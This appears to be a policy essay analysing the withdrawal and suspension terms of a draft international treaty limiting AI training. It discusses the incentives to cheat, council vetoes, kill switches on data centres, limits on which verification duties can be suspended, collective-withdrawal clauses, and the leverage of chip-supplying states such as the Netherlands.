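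The terms also make cheating look cheaper than leaving. Suppose losing its chips would cost a country $50 billion. If it left, it would certainly lose them. If it trained in secret and had a 60% chance of being caught and losing them, its expected loss would be $30 billion. An unhappy government would prefer to leave openly only if the penalty for secret training were much heavier than the penalty for leaving, or if detection were close to certain. The draft allows force in both cases and does not set different penalties for them.

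A founder that gave notice would keep its council seat for the 12 months, so it could veto any arrangement for its own chips. If the United States left, China would be the only council member. Because the council decides by consensus, China alone could then amend the treaty, choose the director-general and order inspections anywhere. From the day a founder gives notice, a charter should bar it from voting on its own departure. If a founder leaves, the council should not be able to amend the treaty until a conference of all parties has met.

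The earlier version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website has almost the same withdrawal terms, but it gives every party a vote in a yearly conference, and any party can block an amendment to the main text by voting against it. The MIRI draft removes most of that influence and leaves withdrawal as difficult as before.

Scher and colleagues also list stronger barriers that they did not adopt. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters. New chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Parties could also put their main data centres in third countries, which could seize them. Any of these would do more than a notice period to stop a 23-day run. The switches would be the worst for accountability, because a government that could lose its data centres overnight would be afraid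 to complain, let alone leave. With data centres in third countries, neither founder would hold the other's machines, but few governments would send their military computing abroad.

### Checks between staying and leaving

A party could suspend a single duty while staying in the treaty. International law already lets states suspend a treaty in response to a serious breach by another party, but *Exiting Custom* (Helfer 2010) notes a presumption against leaving only part of a treaty, so the charter would have to name the duties that can be suspended. Recent practice shows that it should exclude verification duties, because states have stopped verification without renouncing the commitments being verified. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START but said that it would respect the treaty's limits on warheads. Iran stopped cooperating with the IAEA in 2025 but stayed in the Non-Proliferation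 Treaty.

An AI charter should therefore never allow a party to suspend the training limits, the counting of chips or access to large sites. It could allow a party to suspend interviews with its researchers, the presence of foreign auditors in its companies' offices, and the transfer of code or models abroad. For example, if Canada found that an interviewer had passed a scientist's ideas to a foreign laboratory, it could stop the interviews for ninety days while the review panel examined the case. The panel could extend or end the suspension. Some banned research might go unnoticed during the suspension, but the authority would still be monitoring the machines that the research needed.

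Another check is a clause that ends the treaty for everyone if enough members leave. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one country's notice of withdrawal ended the agreement for all members after two years, and Japan's 1934 notice did so in 1936. The Genocide Convention of 1948 would lapse if departures left it with fewer than 16 parties. Such a clause gives members strong leverage over an institution, but in an AI treaty it would free every developer from the rules at once, including those with no complaint. It could also help the founders impose new terms. Helfer recounts how the United States and the European Community left the old world trade agreement together in the 1990s, which pushed developing countries into accepting a new one on American and European terms.

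A safer rule would let collective notice suspend the council's power to change the rules while keeping the existing limits in force. If 50 of 150 parties gave notice within six months and cited the same abuse, the council could not amend the treaty or raise a threshold until a conference of all parties had met. Inspections would continue. The founders would probably object that fifty states with few chips could block their decisions. But the founders would lose only the power to change the rules, for a few months, and the director-general could still tighten a limit in an emergency.

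Most of the difficulty with Article XV comes from treating every leaver as a future violator. An independent finding of abuse could separate the two:

> If the Review Panel finds that the Authority has seriously or repeatedly breached this Charter, and the Council has not remedied the breach within six months, a Party may leave the Authority on ninety days' notice. The training limits still bind that Party. It keeps its declared chips, and Panel-approved inspectors from other Parties shall monitor them.

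Brazil could then leave the authority but not the ban. Since 1991, Brazil and Argentina have run a joint agency that inspects both countries' nuclear material alongside the IAEA, so a regional inspectorate has a precedent. It would need trained staff before anyone left, so parties would have to pay for inspectors they might never use. The founders would also lose the information that Article X(4) gives them, and they might refuse the clause for that reason. They could keep the measurements of chips and training runs, which the substitute inspectors would share, and give up the rest.

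States that host chip production have more bargaining power than other middle powers, but they would find it hard to use from inside the treaty. If the Netherlands left, Article XV might require it to hand over or disable ASML's most advanced machines, the source of its influence. A threat to stop making chips would work slowly because existing chips last several years, and it would be weaker still if the council had already capped production. Expelling inspectors from the factories would hurt the authority within weeks, because it would no longer know where new chips were going. But the other parties would treat this as a breach, since it is also the step most likely to help smugglers.

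The Dutch government would have the most bargaining power before it ratified. The founders would need the treaty to cover the factories and their suppliers from the first day, and Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" may join the council. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which all supply essential machines, materials or memory chips, could agree to ratify together, and only if the charter gave parties other than the founders a vote on amendments and a right to leave after a finding of abuse. Taiwan could not sign, but it could make its informal cooperation depend on the same terms. The founders could threaten sanctions, but a dispute with these suppliers would delay the monitoring the founders wanted from the treaty.
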